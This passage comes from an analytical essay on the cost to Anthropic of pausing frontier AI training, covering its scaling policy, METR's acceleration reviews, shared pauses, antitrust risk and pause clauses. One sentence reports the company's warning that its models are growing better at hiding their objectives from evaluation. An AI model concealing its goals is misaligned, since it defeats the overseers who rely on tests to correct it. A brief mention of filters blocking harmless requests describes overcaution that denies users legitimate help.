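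Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewriting, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its next class of models from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought they might well build such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought either would be a bad idea even on safety grounds, because other developers would not follow.

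Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade governments to act. Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that stopped might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause could sometimes be the best way to warn of the danger.

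The argument that safety research needs money is a weak objection to a pause of up to a year. In the cash model, if Anthropic stopped training and lost 3% of its sales each month, it would still have $213 billion after twelve months, which could pay for a great deal of safety research. The argument that safety research needs access to advanced models is better, and it gets stronger the longer the pause lasts. In the first months, Anthropic's researchers would still have its newest models to study, including unreleased ones. After a year or two, they might be studying models that no longer resembled the most dangerous ones.

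Influence is harder to judge, because it is only worth something if Anthropic uses it. In February, a commenter replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong complained that the company treated the lack of political will as something it couldn't change, when Amodei could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. In September he called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. People probably paid more attention because he runs one of the leading companies.

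As Anthropic grows, it also takes on commitments that make further growth more necessary. Amodei says the company plans its purchases of computing power around a pessimistic forecast of demand, to limit the risk of buying too much. But even that forecast assumes Anthropic will keep selling competitive models. Each long contract gives the people who would decide on a pause another reason to hope that the next model is safe.

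### How money could work earlier

Commercial pressure could affect Anthropic's safety assessments without anyone consciously putting profit ahead of safety. Suppose a test result is ambiguous, and a researcher knows that one reading of it would delay a launch by six months. The researcher might ask for a second test before accepting that reading, but accept the more convenient reading without one. If many honest people did this, the company could end up with a biased assessment.

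Karnofsky says that risk assessment under the old policy felt "subject to distortive pressures", because staff knew what would follow if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold. GovAI likewise notes that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could require costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky treats this as a reason to make the rules less rigid, because staff can be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it doesn't force the company to stop.

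That may well produce better risk reports. But it removes the pressure on the evidence because much of what used to depend on the evidence no longer does. Anthropic would be freer both to say that a model was dangerous and to carry on.

The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic gave up the promise when its leaders expected that it might soon have to keep it. Commenters on LessWrong called this a broken promise, and one recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy really did bind the company. The same commenter argued that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time." Karnofsky answers that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and that his early writing on such policies included an exception for reckless competitors. He is right about the formal position, but he also accepts that Anthropic is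 responsible for giving people the impression of a firm promise.

Another commenter raised the financial conflict of interest. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and so did Karnofsky through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Karnofsky is therefore hardly a neutral judge of how much a pause should be allowed to cost, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

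Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects commercial pressure to affect thresholds too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report, he predicts that AI companies will change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written after the February rewrite, he said many people now expected some effort from Anthropic but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans."

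According to The State of AI, Coxon, a former employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," and it publishes the goals partly so that missing them will be embarrassing.

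Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting teams across the company to make Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons, even though the filters they added sometimes blocked harmless requests and annoyed customers. He thinks Anthropic would have done less without a written goal. So the company doesn't always put commercial interests first, although filters cost much less than a pause would.

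#### What the prospectus adds

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to look like a normal business in its prospectus. He complains that the company mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary product faults. The central warning does begin "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). That sentence does not mention that the chief executive shares those concerns.

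But Anthropic did tell investors that AI could pose existential risks and that the company's own safeguards "are incomplete". Its lawyers also had a reason to prefer vague language, because errors could create liability. The State of AI argues that candour used to do Anthropic no harm, and even helped its brand, but would now hurt the company. This is plausible, though Anthropic could also be sued for leaving out a known danger.

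Critics have also accused Anthropic of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger of its models to make them sound powerful. Bloomberg describes this charge of "doom marketing" as long-running. Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in June, only days after it had confidentially filed to go public. The two charges can both be true, since Anthropic could exaggerate the danger to customers and play it down to investors. But together they make almost any statement by Anthropic look commercial, which makes them hard to test.

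The scope for biased judgement may also be growing. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". If tests become less conclusive, the decision will depend more on the people interpreting them.

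### The choice as an inequality

Anthropic should pause if the harm it would avert, as the decision-makers value it, exceeds the cost:

*p × s × H > C*

Here *p* is the chance that carrying on would cause a catastrophe that a pause could prevent if no rival took Anthropic's place. *H* is the harm from that catastrophe in dollars, *C* is the cost of the pause, and *s* is the share of the danger that the pause would remove after rivals responded. *s* is 1 if rivals do nothing and 0 if they fill the gap completely.

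The table uses small invented numbers, with *H* fixed at $1,000 billion.

| Case | *p* | *s* | Harm averted | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 1 | $50bn | $20bn | Pause |
| The cost triples | 5% | 1 | $50bn | $60bn | Carry on |
| Rivals fill 70% of the gap | 5% | 0.3 | $15bn | $20bn | Carry on |
| Staff judge the danger a little lower | 3% | 1 | $30bn | $20bn | Pause |
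| Rivals fill 40% of the gap | 5% | 0.6 | $30bn | $20bn | Pause |
| Lower danger, and rivals fill 40% | 3% | 0.6 | $18bn | $20bn | Carry on |

The last three rows illustrate the critics' argument. Someone could defend an estimate of 3% instead of 5%, or a belief that rivals would fill 40% of the gap. The decision changes only when both are adopted. If commercial pressure pushed several estimates slightly in the same direction, the company could decide against a pause even though each judgement looked reasonable.

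The more a pause costs, the more evidence it takes to justify one. If a pause costs $20 billion and rivals don't respond, the decision-makers should pause once they think the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. At $60 billion, the chance has to be above 6%. If rivals would also fill 70% of the gap, it has to be above 20%, and very few early warnings would convince people that the risk is that high.

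These numbers are far too small for the danger that Anthropic's leaders describe. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and the decision-makers valued each life at only $1 million, the harm would be $8,000 trillion. Suppose a pause cut the share price 30% below the listing price, costing investors $450 billion, and rivals filled 70% of the gap. The pause would still be worthwhile if, before accounting for rivals' response, it had more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% covers all AI development, so it can't simply replace *p*. But somebody who takes it seriously would have trouble arguing that investors' losses alone make a pause too expensive.

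The belief about rivals therefore matters much more than the cost. Anthropic's policy suggests that a lone pause could make the world less safe, so *s* could be negative. If it is, a lone pause does harm even if it costs the company nothing. Commercial pressure would do the most damage if it made people at Anthropic too sure that a lone pause is harmful, because no improvement in the company's finances would then change their minds.

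The belief is reasonable, since Anthropic has close competitors that could rent the chips it gave up. It is also convenient, and nobody has tested it with a long pause. The short pauses in 2026 are weak evidence against its bleakest version. OpenAI paused some of its training in August without any promise from its rivals, and Anthropic had paused some of its own that summer.

#### Risk reduction for each unit of "business pain"

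Karnofsky wants companies to get the most risk reduction they can "per unit of business pain". He worries that rules which burden companies heavily and achieve little will divert safety staff from better work and turn people against safety rules in general. He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake.

Ranking safeguards by the harm they avert per dollar is a sensible way to choose which to buy first, but it doesn't show when to stop buying. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion of harm, while a pause costs $20 billion and averts a further $50 billion. Monitoring averts $10 of harm per dollar and the pause only $2.50, so Anthropic should start with monitoring. But the pause would still be worth $30 billion more than it cost. A company that always looked for the best ratio could keep finding other safeguards that rank higher and never pause.

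Under the old promise to pause, the company was not supposed to consider cost. The new policy requires a delay in two situations. In all others, the company weighs the risks of carrying on against the benefits. It has promised to explain that judgement in its risk reports, so the accuracy of those reports matters much more.

### What METR found in the August risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has checked one of those judgements. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when AI makes two years' normal progress in one year, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, together they give models the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold increase.

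In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

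In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study, came out the same day. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A combined score from many benchmarks gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

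Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had told investors that week only that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and did not say until November 10 that it had.

#### Why the August wording doesn't prove bias

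The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it could honestly write "not yet". The more serious fault is that the public version left out how plausible it was that the true figure exceeded 2, which readers needed to judge how close the company was.

People without Anthropic shares also underestimated the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's August estimate was much closer to what METR later found.

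Anthropic also gained little by staying below the threshold, because crossing it would not in itself have required a pause.

An earlier error makes the critics' case somewhat stronger. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey about automating research. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but relied on later evidence.

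Both the miscounted answer and the August wording made the situation sound safer than the evidence justified. That could easily be chance, since two fair coin tosses both come up heads a quarter of the time. Anthropic also turned on costly protections in May 2025 without proof that the risk was high, and if that was a mistake, it was on the side of caution. Six or seven reassuring errors in a row would be much harder to explain without bias.

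#### Why the November announcement doesn't prove good faith

Anthropic may have announced that it had met the threshold simply because the evidence had changed. By November it had newer models than in July, and its policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

But it also had less admirable reasons to speak up. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so silence would have looked bad. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors could have sued it for leaving out an important fact. The news may even have helped the sale, because Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that speeds up AI research, and reaching the safety threshold was a sign to investors that the plan was working.

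The redactions in METR's study are just as ambiguous. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. He has a good safety reason for keeping the details secret, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but he would have just as much reason to do so if he cared only about Anthropic's lead.

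Outsiders still learned far more than they would have if Anthropic had refused to take part, and Mowshowitz credits the company with allowing the investigation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a smaller METR review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It allowed the review to appear without redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A company determined to hide bad news would probably not have given critics so much material.

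Mowshowitz also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company. Legislators could then compare what its staff wrote privately with what it published. That comparison would be better evidence of bias than the August wording or the November announcement, particularly if the documents showed staff discussing what a threshold would cost before deciding whether a model had crossed it.

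### The founders' pledges

The seven founders own shares worth about $200 billion at the December 3 price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg, and can do so without giving up the founders' special voting share. If all seven honor their pledges, they will give away about $160 billion at that price and keep about $40 billion.

| A 30% fall in the share price | Loss |
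|---|---|
| To the shares the founders keep | $12bn |
| To the shares they have pledged | $48bn |
| Total | $60bn |

The pledges therefore reduce the founders' private loss by four-fifths. If they split the $40 billion equally, each would have about $5.7 billion before the fall and $4.0 billion after it. Few people would risk a catastrophe to have $5.7 billion instead of $4.0 billion, which weakens the crudest version of the critics' argument, that the founders want to get rich.

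But the pledges don't reduce the total loss. Founders who care about the causes they intend to support may count all $48 billion as a cost of pausing. If a charity could save a life for every $5,000, $48 billion would save 9.6 million lives. No charity could spend so much at that rate, but the example shows why generous founders might feel the loss more strongly than selfish ones. They would also find a wish to protect their donations easier to defend, to themselves and to others, than a wish to protect their own fortunes.

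The gifts will depend on Anthropic's success for as long as the founders or the recipients hold the shares. If the founders gave the shares away now and the recipients sold them, a later fall in the price would cost the recipients nothing. But a large sale could itself push the price down, so the founders would probably have to spread it over years.

The founders' pledges don't cover the shares of other employees, who do much of the work of reading test results and drafting risk reports. Some of these employees have also made donations, which Anthropic has matched, but those who still hold most of their wealth in options would lose heavily in a long pause.

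Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. It has no such rule for Amodei and McCandlish, the two founders who make the final decision. The policy lets them go ahead on their own if they conclude that a model is safe enough regardless of what rivals are doing, and requires approval from the board and the trust only if their case depends heavily on that comparison.

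## Would a pause shared by all the leading companies cost Anthropic less?

A shared pause would cost Anthropic less. In the cash model, a year without training uses $23 billion if no customers leave, compared with $35 billion if Anthropic stops alone and loses 3% of its sales each month. Most of the saving would come after the pause, because Anthropic would restart level with its rivals and would not have to spend years catching up.

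| Twelve months without training | Shared pause | Lone pause, 3% monthly loss | Lone pause, 10% monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $67.2bn | $55.4bn | $36.2bn |
| Cash used | $23.0bn | $34.8bn | $54.0bn |
| Monthly sales at the end | $5.6bn | $3.9bn | $1.6bn |
| Yearly growth then needed to stay solvent to the end of 2030 | none | 27% | over 100% |

The last row assumes that customers stop leaving on the day training resumes, which flatters the lone pause.

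### What a shared pause would not fix

Anthropic would still owe the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year from September 30, 2026. Interest would also keep adding to its debts, by almost $4 billion in a year if it had issued all $42 billion of the Broadcom notes.

Anthropic would probably also miss some growth. If its sales stayed flat, it would make about $15 billion less in sales over the year than on the slower of Cape Fear Advisors' two growth paths. If it paused alone and sales fell 3% a month, it would make $26 billion less. But sales might keep growing without new models if Anthropic used its idle training chips to serve customers. If they grew along the slower path, Anthropic would use only $8.5 billion over the year.

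The main danger is falling prices. Every leading company would have idle training chips, and none could win customers with a better model, so they might compete by charging less. If that cut Anthropic's sales by 20% from the first month, Anthropic would use $36.4 billion during the shared pause, slightly more than in the lone pause with a 3% monthly loss.

The cost to Anthropic would also depend on the terms of the pause. If the companies stopped training but could still release finished models, Anthropic might lose customers while it held back its own.

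### What the companies have offered to do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described how much AI was already speeding up its own research. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

AI company employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

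Dario Amodei went further on September 12 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and holding talks with China while continuing to limit chip exports. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk backed him within about an hour, Sam Altman the same afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

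Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
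- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth part could amount to a shared pause if every company reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

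OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company crosses each threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

#### What Anthropic will do alone

Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic was slowing down a little on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. It also adopted a 14-day version of the proposed wait, during which safety and security staff can use the new model. Parekh notes that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

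About $47 billion of the coming year's computing, or $129 million a day, goes to research and training. If all that capacity had stood idle for six weeks, the delay would have cost $5.4 billion. The real cost must be far lower, since pretraining is only part of the work and other research could use the chips.

### The price of a 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic could sell the new model in the meantime and keep training, using an older model to help its researchers. The wait would therefore cost much less than a pause of the same length.

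The delay to the next model depends on how much the new model would have sped up research:

*Delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)*

If the new model makes research 20% faster, the speed-up is 1.2. Researchers who use the old model for 90 days do what would have taken 75 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. In the table, each lost day costs $129 million of research computing.

| Wait | Delay if research would be 20% faster | Cost | Delay if research would be 50% faster | Cost |
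|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | $0.3bn | 5 days | $0.6bn |
| 60 days | 10 days | $1.3bn | 20 days | $2.6bn |
| 90 days | 15 days | $1.9bn | 30 days | $3.9bn |

Both speed-ups are guesses. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but that took several models, so a 50% speed-up from a single model would be large.

The cost would recur with each major model. Three 90-day waits in a year, for models that each made research 20% faster, would cause a total delay of 45 days and cost $5.8 billion, about 8% of the year's computing bill. If a model made research five times faster, a 90-day wait would delay its successor by 72 days. The rule would therefore slow companies down most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

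If Anthropic lost no customers, stopping all training for 60 to 90 days would use at most $3.8 billion to $5.7 billion of cash. The company would spend most of that even without a stop, because its bills are rising.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links investor pressure to the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. That may be right, but the cost of one longer wait doesn't explain the gap very well, because Anthropic had just accepted a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, longer than any delay in the table. A better justification is that the waits would recur, and a company that waited alone would fall further behind with every model.

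In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might need six more generations once AI is fully improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would give safety researchers only a couple of months per generation.

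### Would the rules just protect the companies that wrote them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies making small custom models can't. A compliance bill of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at the third quarter's pace, but more than many start-ups earn.

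Amodei's law would exempt developers well behind the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's objection. But the exemption wouldn't help a company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of complying as it got there. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify. If the law covered those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

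Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a good answer to the claim that rules would ruin the industry, but established companies can thrive under rules that keep newcomers out.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow the race. A freeze benefits whoever is ahead, but Anthropic had a poor third quarter against OpenAI, so September was an odd time for it to try to keep the rankings as they were. Amodei also now wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own training.

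### What if others carry on?

Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over China's. According to Parekh, he says this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A twelve-month pause by American companies alone could therefore use up that entire lead.

This would reduce Anthropic's sales. Cursor has already built a model on top of a Chinese one, and other customers could do the same if American models stopped improving. If customers left at 1% a month, Anthropic would use $27.2 billion over the year instead of $23.0 billion. They would probably leave faster towards the end, as Chinese models caught up. China would have to join for a year-long pause to be as cheap as estimated in the financial model.

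Cheating by companies inside the agreement would also be a problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. If a rival secretly kept training, Anthropic would be pausing alone, which over a year would cost it another $12 billion to $31 billion, not counting the cost of catching up.

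An agreement could survive if inspectors usually found violations within a few months, because pausing alone for three months would cost Anthropic only $1 billion to $3 billion more than a shared pause of the same length. Evaluators embedded in the companies might find violations that quickly, since they could see job logs and talk to staff. They would still have to tell training from ordinary work, because the same chips can do both, and no company could be sure that a foreign rival that refused to let them in was complying.

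Felstead adds that the companies would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks even "pacing", a slower but continuous advance, has no agreed meaning yet, let alone a means of enforcement.

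### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A promise by AI companies not to develop or release models could look like an agreement of this kind.

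Felstead says the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses and tells the others, who then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work better also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

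A safety defence might not succeed either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat a catastrophic danger differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down and so making paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs cite the executives' public replies to the essay and the employees' July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Four executives' public praise for an essay is much weaker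 evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. If the plaintiffs won, the law would triple their damages, so each $1 billion of lost value would cost the companies $3 billion.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, the partial stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in August would have been lawful because each company acted alone.

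Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay. He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. That is true of work a company does alone, but much less true of a joint decision to stop. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

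Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies too, but he would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on when they would weigh the benefits of an agreed pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Guidance would make safety talks less risky, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and state attorneys general could ignore federal enforcement policy.

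Congress could largely remove the problem by ordering the pause itself, because companies obeying a law would not be conspiring. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that any AI law would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

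### Would a government order cancel the bills?

A shared pause probably wouldn't cost Anthropic less, because the company would probably still be bound by its computing contracts. American courts sometimes excuse a party when an unexpected event makes its side of a contract impracticable or destroys the contract's purpose. A ban on training wouldn't clearly do either, since Anthropic could still legally pay for the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

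Anthropic's own campaign could also weaken its claim, because it would have trouble calling a law unexpected after spending months asking for it. The unpublished cloud agreements may deal with government orders directly, but Anthropic hasn't mentioned a pause in any of the exits it has described.

Suppliers would struggle to fill the idle capacity, because Anthropic's rivals would have spare chips too. They could seek customers in science or among smaller AI developers, and use some of the capacity to run existing models, but probably only at lower prices. If Anthropic rented out a tenth of its research capacity at half the price it pays, it would recover about $2.4 billion, compared with $4.7 billion at full price. Cloud companies could also postpone new data centres, but this would help their own finances more than Anthropic's.

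### How Anthropic could make a pause cheaper in advance

A "pause clause" would let Anthropic move part of the minimum payments due during a pause to the end of the contract. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, and roughly two-thirds of its computing goes to research. Postponing two-thirds of the payments would defer about $23 billion, almost exactly the cash Anthropic would use in a shared year without training. At 9% interest, delaying that amount by a year would cost the suppliers about $2 billion. If the chance of a pause in any year were 10%, a fair price for the clause would be about $200 million a year.

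Suppliers would worry that Anthropic might declare a "safety pause" whenever sales were weak. A contract clause would avoid this if it applied only when the government ordered all the leading developers to stop. Amazon and Google, as large shareholders, would probably accept such a clause more readily than the lenders financing the chip leases.

No leading developer has announced a clause of this kind, though one could be in the parts of the agreements that Anthropic blacked out. Some of Anthropic's existing terms would help, even though they weren't written for a pause. It can end its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027, give up some undelivered Microsoft capacity, and pay part of its chip rent with notes instead of cash. Shorter contracts would give it more freedom but would cost more.

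A simpler option would be for Anthropic to set aside a reserve of $23 billion, about 9% of the $248 billion it holds at the start of the cash model, and promise to spend it only during a pause. The money would earn interest in the meantime. The company already has enough cash, but a reserve would stop managers from committing all of it to new computing contracts. Anthropic has announced no such fund.

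Insurance looks less promising, because ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage and an insurer would be wary of covering a pause that the customer could choose to start. If the chance of a government-ordered pause were 5% a year, insuring $23 billion would cost about $1.2 billion a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. A shared pause would bring claims from every insured developer at once, so pooling their premiums would spread very little of the risk. None of the leading developers has announced a policy like this either.
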